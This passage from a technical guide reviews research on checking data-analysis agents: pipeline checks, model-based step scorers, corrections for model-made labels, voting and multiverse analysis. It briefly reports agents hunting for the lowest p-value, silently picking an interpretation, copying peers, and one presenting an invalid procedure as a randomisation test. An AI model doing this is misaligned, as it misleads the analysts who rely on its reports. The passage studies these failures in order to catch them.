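Automatic repair recovered many correct counts for the faults it was designed for. On six new kinds of fault, however, it returned 102 wrong counts in 216 tasks and marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified. Withholding gave 53 wrong counts on the same tasks, all from faults that the invariant can't detect. For example, a search for one word may also return longer words that begin with it, which affects both sides of the equation equally.

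A simple check often works as well as a more elaborate one. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine real databases with one filter name changed, and 89.8% of their answers were wrong. Rejecting any request whose filter name wasn't on the database's published list reduced the share of wrong answers to 21.0%. The full set of checks did no better (21.3%).

### Models as checkers

Having a model read the code and look for mistakes takes less effort than writing checks, and debugging benchmarks give some idea of how well it works. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Stop at One Error?*, collected 1,117 faulty data-analysis programs and asked models to find the line that caused the crash, without running the code. The best of ten models on the full set found the cause in 48.3% of the programs with one bug. For programs with several bugs, the best result was 21.4%. Errors involving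 pandas were the hardest. Three models were right on about 28 to 41% of these, compared with 65 to 88% of errors involving the machine learning library scikit-learn.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would surely do better. An agent that can run the code also sees the error message. The bigger limitation is that the benchmark contains no silent errors, because Yang and colleagues discarded every faulty program that ran to the end. A high score would therefore not show that a model can find silent errors.

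*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) directly examined silent errors by studying models that score each step of another model's work. Most of these scorers were trained on mathematics, and they made two opposite mistakes with data analysis. In one case, an agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5 km risk zone on a map and saved the image. The zone was missing, but the scorer accepted the step because the code had run. In another, an agent guessed a column name and got an error message. Scorers tended to treat such errors as fatal, although they are often harmless because the agent can read the message and correct the name.

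Qiu and colleagues trained their own scorer, DataPRM, which can run code on the data before it scores a step. It gives a score of 1 to a correct step, 0.5 to a step with a mistake that is easy to correct, and 0 to a step with a mistake that ruins the analysis. An agent tried each of DABStep's 450 tasks 16 times, and different methods each chose one of the 16 answers.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
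|---|---|
| Best of the ready-made step scorers | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, a general model, as judge | 36.9% |
| Most common answer | 38.0% |
| DataPRM's method without running code or the half mark | 38.9% |
| DataPRM's method with running code, without the half mark | 39.8% |
| The agent's own model as scorer | 39.8% |
| DataPRM | 40.9% |

The ready-made scorers and DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than a simple vote, while the agent's own model did better. DataPRM beat the vote by 13 tasks, about four of which came from its ability to run code. DataPRM beat the agent's own model by five tasks, although it is far smaller. This is a small gain for a check that uses about three times as many tokens as one of the ready-made scorers.

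Fixed rules and models catch different errors. A model can detect that a method doesn't suit the question, which a row count can't. But the AI auditor described earlier missed errors of direction that a simple comparison of signs caught.

### Where to place the checks

The table lists checks that suit most analyses. They are cheap enough to run every time, apart from the last one.

| After | Check | What it catches | When it raises a false alarm |
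|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | Count the files and rows; look at the date range, column types and share of missing values | A missing file, a partial download, numbers read as text | A period really has no data |
| Joining | Confirm that each key appears as often as it should, and that no keys have disappeared | Duplicated and dropped records | The analysis needs several rows per key |
| Filtering | Confirm that the rows kept, removed and undecided add up to the rows before; list the column's values | A misspelt value, an ignored filter, lost records | A category really is absent |
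| Aggregating | Confirm that the groups add up to the overall total; compare the total with an independent figure | Dropped groups, double counting | Groups overlap, or the figures are rounded |
| Modelling | Count the rows the model used; repeat the analysis on shuffled data | Rows dropped without notice, effects found in pure noise | Shuffled data show an effect by chance |

The checks after loading and aggregating would have caught two of the problems in the New Brunswick task. A program that counted its input files would have found 11 instead of 12. Comparing the group totals with the overall total would have shown that pandas had dropped the records with no organisation.

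After a join, the program should check the keys as well as the number of rows, because duplicated and missing orders can cancel out in the row count. In pandas, adding `validate="one_to_one"` to the join stops the program if an order number appears twice in either table. This option doesn't detect missing orders, so the program should also compare the order numbers before and after the join.

A filter leaves a record undecided when the value it tests is missing. In a database, a record with no country satisfies neither `country = 'USA'` nor `NOT country = 'USA'`. If 60 records out of 100 are from the USA, 30 are from elsewhere and 10 have no country, the two filters return 60 and 30. An analyst who expects the counts to add up to 100 will suspect a fault in the software. The filters worked correctly, but the analyst still has to decide what to do with the 10 records that have no country.

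Shuffling the data tests whether an analysis finds effects that aren't there. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question to answer on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They repeated the questions after shuffling every column separately, which destroys any relationship between the columns. For each dataset, the agent made 100 runs on the real data and 100 on shuffled data, with small changes such as irrelevant extra columns or a leading remark in the question.

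For an affirmative conclusion, the average answer on the real data had to be clearly above 50, and the answers on real and shuffled data had to overlap by less than 20%. Five datasets met both conditions. Five others met neither because the agent's average answer was no. The last, about class sizes in Californian schools, had an average of 55.8, but its answers on real and shuffled data overlapped by 28%.

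A single run could have produced a yes on any of the 11 datasets. On shuffled data, the agent sometimes misunderstood statistical significance, or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. A model's estimates of how stable the conclusion was correlated only weakly with the actual variation, at 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

For this check, the agent has to repeat its whole analysis from the start on the shuffled data. Running the saved script on shuffled data takes much less computation, but it tests only the analysis that the agent finally chose. If the agent chose that analysis because it gave a low p-value, rerunning the script doesn't repeat the search that led to it. Rewolinski and colleagues found that about five runs were enough to classify most of the datasets, though the three closest cases needed far more.

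### What false alarms cost

Every check sometimes flags a correct step, and these false alarms add up. If a pipeline has ten independent checks and each wrongly stops 2% of correct runs, about 18% of correct runs will stop. Someone then has to look into each stopped run, and people who see many false alarms tend to start ignoring the checks.

The proportion of alarms that are false also depends on how rare faults are. In the catalogue experiment, the second model flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault and 13.9% of those without. At those rates, about a third of its alarms would be false if a quarter of all runs had a fault, and about three quarters would be false if only one run in 20 did.

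An agent can introduce an error by changing correct code in response to a false alarm, so a checker that is wrong too often does more harm than good, as the arithmetic of repair showed. Dip and colleagues limit this with a sensible rule. Their software withholds a result only if the result breaks an invariant that every correct result must satisfy. If the check relies on a pattern learned from earlier data, such as a typical range of values, the software only issues a warning.

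An analyst can make some checks stop the program and others flag a result for review. The program should stop if an order number appears twice in a table meant to list each order once. If revenue rises by 30%, the program should produce a note for a person to read, because sales do sometimes rise that much.

### Why a wrong reading passes every check

Suppose the manager of the shop asks for "revenue in March". Customers placed all 100 orders in March, but the ten who paid in instalments paid the second $25 in April. The orders are worth $5,000, and the shop received $4,750 in March. A program can calculate either figure from complete files, with correct joins and totals that add up. If the manager wanted the money received and the agent calculated the value of the orders, none of the checks in the table will find the mistake, because they compare the program with the data and not with what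 the manager meant.

*Ambig-DS* (2026) measures how agents handle ambiguous requests. It takes fully specified data-science tasks and edits them so that more than one reading is plausible, for example by leaving unclear what the agent should predict or how to measure success. Five agents did worse on the ambiguous versions. Their programs usually ran without errors, but predicted the wrong thing or optimised the wrong measure.

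Under idealised conditions, letting the agents ask one clarifying question recovered much of the loss. But the agents were poor at judging when to ask. They asked about tasks that were already clear when the prompt encouraged questions, and chose an interpretation of ambiguous tasks without saying so when the prompt discouraged questions.

*Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of data-analysis agents, lists this among the field's unsolved problems. It also describes a related problem, in which the agent is unsure what the data mean rather than what the user wants. The agent may be only fairly confident that a column called `amt_net` holds revenue after refunds, but once it writes the column name into a query, later steps use the guess as if it were a fact.

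The easiest remedy is to make the agent say in one sentence how it interpreted the question before it gives any figures, such as "Revenue means the value of orders placed in March, whether or not the customer has paid in full." The manager can then tell whether this is the right question without reading any code.

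## Correcting estimates built on labels made by a model

A model can also produce the data that a program analyses. In a common pipeline, the model labels thousands of texts or records, for instance as complaints or not, and a script then compares the share of complaints between groups. The column of labels can pass the checks in the previous section, with the right number of rows and no missing values, even if many of the labels are wrong. How much these errors distort the result depends on which records the model mislabels.

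### What wrong labels do to a comparison

Sensitivity is the share of true complaints that the model labels as complaints. Specificity is the share of all other records that it correctly labels as something else. If the true share of complaints is $p$, the model will on average report

$$p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

Suppose a model detects complaints with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and complaints make up 30% of the messages to one shop and 40% of those to another. The model labels 30.5% and 39% of the messages as complaints, so a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 8.5. When the error rates are the same in both groups, the errors can hide a difference but don't create one, because the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), here 0.85.

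Unequal error rates can create a false difference between groups. Suppose complaints make up 30% of messages at both shops, but the second shop's customers are more sarcastic, which lowers the model's specificity there to 90%. The model's labels give complaint rates of 30.5% and 34%. With 5,000 messages from each shop, this false difference is highly significant (z = 3.7), even though at least 90% of the labels are correct in both shops. Labelling more messages the same way would only make the difference look more certain.

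A more accurate model can give a worse estimate. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated 10,000 patients, some of whom took a new antibiotic, and labelled their records for side effects in three ways. The true regression coefficient for the drug was 1.0.

| Errors in the labels | Accuracy | Estimated coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| More missed side effects among patients on the new drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
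| More missed side effects among the other patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

Yang and Wang then relabelled the texts from two published studies, using eight models for each study. In a trial of a reading programme, human graders' scores gave an effect of 0.44 on pupils' essays, while the models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. In a study of Russian state television, human labels showed that coverage linked officials to good economic news more than to bad, but labels from two of the eight models showed the opposite. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns that a researcher who switches models mid-project could reverse the conclusion without changing the analysis.

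### How often the conclusion changes

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether by accident or on purpose. To measure it, they gave 18 models 37 labelling tasks from social science datasets, with five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from the model's labels with the one from human labels.

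| Labels from | False effect | Missed effect | Effect in the wrong direction | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random guessing | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect. Missed effects were the most common error for every model, which is expected if labelling errors mostly shrink differences. But the models also produced false effects about three times as often as random guessing, which suggests that their labelling error rates often differed between the groups.

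Some of these errors are less serious than they sound, since a change in the p-value from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a missed effect. The risk of a false effect approached 70% when the p-value from the human labels was just above 0.05, but wrong conclusions also occurred far from that threshold. Accurate labels did not reliably prevent them either. On one task, a model scored 93% on F1, a common measure of labelling accuracy, but its labels led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

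Someone who wants a particular result can usually get it by trying different models and prompts. Where there was no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt falsely showed one for 94% of hypotheses. Where there was an effect, at least one combination hid it for 98% of hypotheses and reversed it for 68%. These figures are high partly because each hypothesis was tested with at least 90 combinations, and even a rare error is likely to occur at least once in that many attempts. With only the seven best models, at least one combination still produced a false effect for 70% of hypotheses.

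Choosing the model and prompt carefully helps an honest researcher only a little. Picking the model that did best on a sample of human labels reduced the overall risk by about four percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o. Adding examples or more detail to the prompt made little difference on average.

### Newer models

All 18 models have since been superseded, so the 31% should not be taken as the risk with a current one. Later studies cover fewer tasks. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) asked models whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. Almost certainly none were, since the reviews predate public chatbots. The five newest models, released in April and May 2026, labelled at most 2% as AI-written under any of the instructions that gave usable output.

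Small changes in procedure could still greatly affect the error rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, made no errors when it received one review at a time, but wrongly labelled 11 to 13% as AI-written when it received ten per request. A researcher who switched to batches to save money could have mistaken these errors for a rise in AI-written reviews.

Current models still make errors when labels are harder to assign. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 to label online comments for hate speech, then estimated the differences between platforms. These estimates were typically off by about five percentage points.

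### Correcting an average with human labels

The remedy is to have people label a random subset of the records and use it to estimate the model's error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general version of this method, which for an average comes down to

$$\text{estimate} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all records}} f_i}_{\text{mean of the model's labels}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{subset}} (Y_i - f_i)}_{\text{mean human-minus-model difference}}$$

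Here $f_i$ is the model's label for record $i$, $Y_i$ is the human label, $N$ is the total number of records and $n$ is the number in the subset. Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

In the shop example, people label 200 messages from each shop. At the second shop, a typical subset contains 14 messages that the model wrongly labelled as complaints and 6 complaints that it missed. The mean difference is (6 − 14)/200, or −4 percentage points, which corrects the estimate from 34% to 30%. At the first shop, the corresponding errors are 7 and 6, so the mean difference is −0.5 points, which corrects the estimate from 30.5% to 30% and removes the false difference between the shops.

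The correction makes the estimate less precise. The 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$\text{estimate} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of } (f-Y)}{n} + \frac{\text{variance of } f}{N}}$$

For the second shop, where the true share is 30%, the options compare as follows:

| Method | Estimate and 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5,000 model labels, uncorrected | 34% ± 1.3 |
| 200 human labels alone | 30% ± 6.4 |
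| Both, with correction | 30% ± 4.5 |

The corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 390 human labels, so the model's 5,000 labels add about as much precision as 190 more human labels would. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the size of the human-labelled subset, so labelling another 50,000 messages with the model would hardly reduce it.

### When the correction works

The method can correct for an inaccurate model, even one whose errors differ between groups, but it needs people to label a random subset, with a known chance of selection for every record. If they label only the messages that look difficult, the model's errors in that subset won't represent its errors in the rest.

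The model's labels must also be independent of the subset. If an analyst adjusts the prompt until the model's labels match the 200 human labels, the model will appear more accurate on those messages than it is on the others. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that reusing data in this way makes the intervals too narrow.

Even when these conditions hold, the corrected estimate may be less precise than one based on human labels alone. The formula helps only if the human-minus-model differences vary less than the human labels do. This is hard to achieve when a category is rare. If 5% of messages are complaints, the variance of the human labels is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.048. If the model is wrong on 5% of messages, the variance of the differences can be about 0.05, so the correction doesn't make the estimate more precise.

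A refined version, called PPI++, reduces the weight of the model's labels when they are uninformative. It estimates this weight from the subset, which adds some error. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed data, PPI++ is more accurate than human labels alone only if the correlation between human and model labels exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. This threshold is 0.33 for $n = 11$ human labels and 0.1 for $n = 102$, so the requirement is mainly a problem for very small subsets. With few labels, the usual confidence intervals for PPI++ are also too narrow. In a test with 20 labels, they contained the true value only 87% of the time.

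### Correcting a regression

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method for regressions, called design-based supervised learning (DSL). A small statistical model learns to predict the human label from the language model's label and other known facts about the record. Each record then gets a corrected value:

$$\tilde Y_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - g_i)$$

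Here $g_i$ is the prediction, $\pi_i$ is the probability of choosing the record for human labelling, and $R_i$ is 1 if people labelled it and 0 if they did not. Suppose people label 200 of 5,000 messages, so $\pi_i$ is 0.04. If the prediction for one of them is 0.9 and the human label is 0, its corrected value is 0.9 − 0.9/0.04 = −21.6. This is far outside the range from 0 to 1 because the message represents 25 messages, nearly all of them unchecked. The analyst then runs the regression on the corrected values instead of the labels. To avoid overfitting, the prediction for each record has to come from a model trained on other records.

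In one simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate led to 95% confidence intervals that contained the true coefficient only 40% of the time. Design-based supervised learning (DSL) corrected the intervals' coverage. It was also more precise than using human labels alone, with 14% less error in a test on bills in the US Congress.

### Why human labels alone are hard to beat

Baumann and colleagues tested DSL and a similar method on their hypotheses. Both greatly reduced false effects, but the share of real effects they missed was up to 60 percentage points higher than with an uncorrected mix of human and model labels. Human labels alone generally gave the best balance between false and missed effects. With 100 human labels, the rate of false effects fell to about 10%, and with 1,000, the overall risk of error was about 20%.

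In the shop example, correction widens the margin of error on the difference between the two shops from under ±2 points to about ±6, so the corrected estimate would usually fail to detect a true difference of 5 points. The uncorrected estimate has the narrower margin, but it is centred on the wrong value.

More surprisingly, the corrected estimates did no better than human labels alone, even though they use the same human labels plus extra information. The test may have left little for the model's labels to add, because no dataset had more than 10,000 records and the human-labeled subset could be as much as 70% of the data. Many of the categories were probably also rare, since some tasks had more than 40.

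Results with newer models are more favourable to correction. Wang and Li repeatedly drew 300 human labels for the hate speech data and 450 for a collection of protest reports, which the models had to classify by type of event. The table gives the typical error of the estimated differences, in percentage points.

| Data and model | Uncorrected | Simple correction | DSL | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
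| Hate speech, GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.9 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Hate speech, Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Protests, GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| Protests, Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 5.2 |

DSL beat human labels alone in every row, but the simple correction did not. Part of DSL's advantage may come from the other variables it uses. The uncorrected labels did best on the protest data because the models' bias there was smaller than the noise from a subset of 450. But an analyst can't know this without human labels, and the uncorrected estimate has no valid interval. Its error also stays the same however many records the model labels, while the error of a corrected estimate falls as people label more.

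Wang and Li reduced the error further by asking the models for the probability of each category instead of only the top label. With DSL, this lowered the error by 0.6 to 4.1%. There is little reason not to do this, since it requires no extra human work.

### Choosing the subset and fixing the prompt

An analyst should make the main decisions before seeing any results:

1. Define the categories and the quantity to estimate in writing.
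2. Have people label a small random set of records, perhaps 100, and use it to choose the model and prompt. Leave these records out of the correction.
3. Fix the model version, the full prompt, the settings, the number of records per request, the treatment of unusable answers and the statistical test. Register this plan with a service that records the date.
4. Draw a new random subset from the remaining records, with separate draws for each group in the comparison. Save the seed and each record's chance of selection.
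5. Have people label the subset without seeing the model's labels.
6. Run the model once on all the remaining records, including the subset, and compute the corrected estimate. The Python package `ppi_py` does this for averages and common regressions.

The size of the subset in step 4 depends on the precision needed. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests labelling 5 to 10% of the records, but precision depends more on the number of labels than on the percentage. By the interval formula, a margin of ±3 points at the second shop requires about 520 human labels with correction and 900 without, while 5% of the messages would be only 250. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides similar formulas for planning a hypothesis test. The labels from step 2 give a rough estimate of the variance to use in these formulas.

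People can also label more of the records where the model's confidence is low, as long as every record has a known chance of selection. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) reduced the number of human labels needed by over 25% this way. Baumann and colleagues found only minor differences between ways of choosing which records people label, so a simple random draw is a reasonable default.

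Step 3 matters even with a correction, because someone who tries 20 prompts, corrects each estimate and keeps the most favourable one can still report a false effect. Thomas and colleagues provide a template for the registration. They also propose a stricter rule of running the fixed procedure on the first suitable model released after the plan. The average wait for such a model would have been about two weeks.

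They tested this rule with a task in which models judged which of two days' meals had fewer calories. In 32 of 44 cases, a procedure that had produced a false effect with one model did not produce one with the next. Chance could explain most of these failures, because a false effect meant choosing the second day in at least 53% of about 100 pairs, and random guessing would do that only 31% of the time. The rule still protects against lucky results, but so does registering a plan for a current model before it has labelled any of the data.

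None of these steps protects against mistakes in the human labels. If the people who label the subset miss the same sarcasm as the model, the human-minus-model difference for those messages is zero, so the correction leaves the error in place.

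## Combining runs and reporting the result

After several runs, an analyst usually has to report one result. Some questions have a single right answer, such as how many orders a shop took in March. A run that gives any other number is wrong, and a majority vote across the runs can correct it. Other questions have several defensible answers, such as whether trading volume rose. A majority vote on those would only show which method the model uses most often, so the report should give the spread of results and explain what causes it.

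To tell whether two runs differ because of a mistake or a legitimate choice, the analyst can find the step where they differ and ask whether a competent person could defend both versions. Duplicating orders in a join is a mistake, while counting revenue by order date or payment date is a choice. The manager who asked the question can often settle that choice, and the question then has one right answer.

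### Majority voting

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each run independently picks the right one with probability $p$. The majority of five runs is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

At $p = 0.7$ this comes to 0.84, so voting helps. At $p = 0.4$ it comes to 0.32, because the wrong answer is more common and usually wins.

The right answer can win with fewer than half the votes if the wrong answers are scattered. If 40% of runs are right and no two wrong runs agree, the most common answer from five runs is right about 71% of the time, with ties broken at random. For numbers, the median is often the simplest form of vote. If three runs give revenue of $5,000, one gives $5,500 because it duplicates some orders, and one gives $4,750 because it loses some, the median is $5,000, while the mean is $5,050, which no run produced.

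The formula applies to one question at a time, so an agent's average accuracy does not show how much voting will help. Of the two agents compared in the section on measuring variation, Agent B would improve from 70% to 84% with voting, while Agent A would stay at 70% because it always solves the same tasks. The results for the 32 Java cases in that section are closer to Agent A's, since a majority of the five runs passed in 23 cases (72%), about the same as the average success rate.

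Pooling runs doesn't add data. If a regression slope has a standard error of 0.2 because the sample is small, the median slope from 100 runs on that sample still has a standard error of about 0.2.

### Runs that share a mistake

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often a model repeats the same wrong answer. In a graduate course, 53 participants wrote their own prompts and asked models from the GPT-4.1 family difficult science and mathematics questions, 50 times per question. On the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Answers from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often but were slightly more accurate.

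Rewording the prompt often didn't help. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every participant who asked. These models are old, but in a smaller test Ding found similar overconfidence in Claude Opus 4.7.

Using several models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option.

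If the errors of $k$ models have an average correlation of $\rho$, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 between nine models that graded the same items, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a higher correlation in forecasting, averaging 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. By the same calculation, the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

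A common way to reduce correlated errors is to choose models from different developers, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of such models are less correlated. It also found higher correlations among more accurate models, so the problem may persist as models improve.

Lower correlation has a limited effect on shared mistakes. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, they both accept the same false claim with probability

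$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each have an error rate of 10% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 4.2% of items. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 3.3%, while halving both error rates at the original correlation lowers it to 2.0%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found much the same in 15 open-weight models. They judged whether a model treated a claim as true by using probes, which are small classifiers applied to the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type of probe, shared mistakes rose slightly. A more accurate second model is therefore usually a better choice than one that is merely different.

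Sometimes every model fails on the same question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together had predicted 2.3%. In a coding test, every model failed on the same 7.9% of the problems, so no vote or other way of choosing among their answers could have scored above 92.1%.

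These tests covered exam questions, forecasts and coding problems. Shared defaults could cause the same trouble in whole data analyses, which the tests did not cover. In the New Brunswick task, for example, five pandas programs could agree because they all dropped the records with no organisation, which is the default mentioned earlier. A query in SQL, the standard database language, would keep those records as a separate group, so asking for one version in pandas and another in SQL would expose the difference.

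Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check for shared errors that needs no answer key. The analyst asks each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

### Voting at every step

Voting can also take place within a run. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting on each move to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, GPT-4.1 mini received the winning strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no other history. The system requested answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, then went on to the next move.

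If an answer is right with probability $p$ and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins by a lead of $k$ votes with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

If each vote is correct with probability $p = 0.999$, requiring a lead of three votes gives the wrong answer about once in a billion steps. The probability of completing a million steps without an error is then about 99.9%, compared with practically zero without voting. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which keeps the amount of computation manageable.

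The system also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers above roughly 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. An earlier version tried to repair bad formatting, but the first two votes on a move were then both wrong more often. This suggests that discarding a malformed answer is better than repairing it. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, but the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

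The task suits voting unusually well because the prompt supplied the strategy, every move had one right answer in a fixed format, and the researchers knew the solution, so they could measure the error rate in advance. Voting is less suited to choosing how to treat missing values, partly because two correct programs for that step rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues leave extending the method to steps that require new ideas for future work.

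Like the compounding formula, this formula treats every step as equally hard. On a step where $p = 0.4$, an answer with a three-vote lead is right only 23% of the time, which is why voting failed on the hardest moves of Checkers Jumping. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with mostly different moves, so mixing models might help more in this puzzle than on exam questions.

Their own method uses the vote to decide whether a move needs more planning. The system accepts the move if all the first answers agree, and otherwise has the model plan several moves ahead before deciding. An analyst could do something similar by having five programs save their row counts and totals after loading, joining and filtering. If all five have 12 files and 9,000 rows after loading, but two have 200 fewer rows than the others after filtering, the filter needs checking.

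### When agents review and copy one another

When a question has several defensible answers, one option is to have the agents discuss their work until they agree. Gao and Xiao tested this with the 150 agents whose first estimates of trading trends had differed widely.

In the second stage, two AI reviewers rated each report and commented on its weaknesses, and the agent then revised its work. Although 42% of agents switched to a different measure, the interquartile range of the estimates changed by less than 11% for every trend. Across the six trends, 28% of estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it.

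In the third stage, each agent saw the five highest-rated reports and revised its own again. Among agents that converged on the same type of measure, the interquartile range fell by 80 to 99%. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio, which the top reports used.

The results for trading volume suggest the agents were mostly copying. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Most agents therefore reversed their conclusion about whether volume was rising, and Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for the switch. A researcher who saw only the closer agreement within each group might have thought the agents had settled the question.

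An analyst who wants agreement between runs to count as evidence should keep the runs isolated from one another. Reviewers can still look for mistakes, but the analyst should keep both the original and the revised results.

### Listing the forks before estimating anything

The pilot was also wasteful, because most agents rediscovered the same forks. Gao and Xiao then developed agentic multiverse analysis, which tests how far a published result depends on its authors' choices. After one agent has reproduced the published estimate, the work proceeds as follows:

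1. A second agent lists the forks. It reads the paper, data and code, and proposes alternatives for each decision, tied to specific variables or files.
2. A third agent validates the options before anyone has computed an alternative estimate. An option has to measure the same thing as the paper, be statistically sound and not duplicate another option. This agent also chooses the significance test.
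3. A fourth agent writes a script that runs a grid of typically 100 to 250 specifications, made by combining the most important forks.
4. A fifth agent reviews the script, and nobody reads the results until the serious faults have been fixed.

Separating the second step from the third stops an agent from rejecting an option because of the result it produces. The review found five faults serious enough to invalidate results and about 40 other major ones. In one case, an agent had presented an invalid procedure as a randomisation test, and the procedure would have produced plausible numbers.

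Gao and Xiao applied the method to ten papers from a management journal and ran 1,755 specifications. They reproduced the published estimates in all ten. The main result kept its direction in at least 64% of specifications for nine papers, but it kept both its direction and its significance in more than half of specifications for only two. The table shows five of the papers.

| Paper | Same direction | Same direction and significant | What mattered most |
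|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | The definition of the outcome |
| C | 95% | 3% | How the standard errors treated units in the same area |
| E | 22% | 0% | Whether units already affected by the policy could serve as a comparison group |
| F (main result) | 100% | 67% | The mathematical form of the treatment variable |
| J | 93% | 47% | A test for effects before the treatment began |

Paper C shows that a routine choice about standard errors can decide whether a result is significant. The treatment applied to whole areas, but the standard errors were calculated as if each smaller unit had received it separately. If a policy covers ten counties with 100 shops each, those 1,000 shops provide much less independent evidence than 1,000 shops chosen one by one. Correcting the standard errors raised the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.150 but hardly changed the estimated effect.

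Paper J shows why the percentages alone are not enough. Its result was significant in 91 of 192 specifications, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the treatment happened, so something other than the treatment probably explains the result.

The published papers contained little information about many of the choices that mattered most. Five of the ten included an explicit claim about robustness or a diagnostic test that their own data did not support. This could happen for innocent reasons. Because the ten papers are not a random sample, they don't show how common the problem is.

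The method itself involves choices that can change the result. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the whole process, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. On Paper I, it found that 46% of specifications supported the conclusion, compared with 10% in the original assessment, because it never proposed a control for existing trends. On another paper, the figure was 38% instead of 0% because GPT-5.6 Sol chose a different significance test. A percentage from such a grid is therefore not the probability that a finding is true. Every specification counts equally, including near-duplicates, and a small study can often fail the significance test even if its effect is real.

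The more useful result is the list of choices that change the conclusion, which the analyst can defend or reject. An assessment typically cost $56 and took about three hours of agent time. Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists of analytic choices from several models, which would make it less likely that an important one is missing.

### Finding the forks in finished analyses

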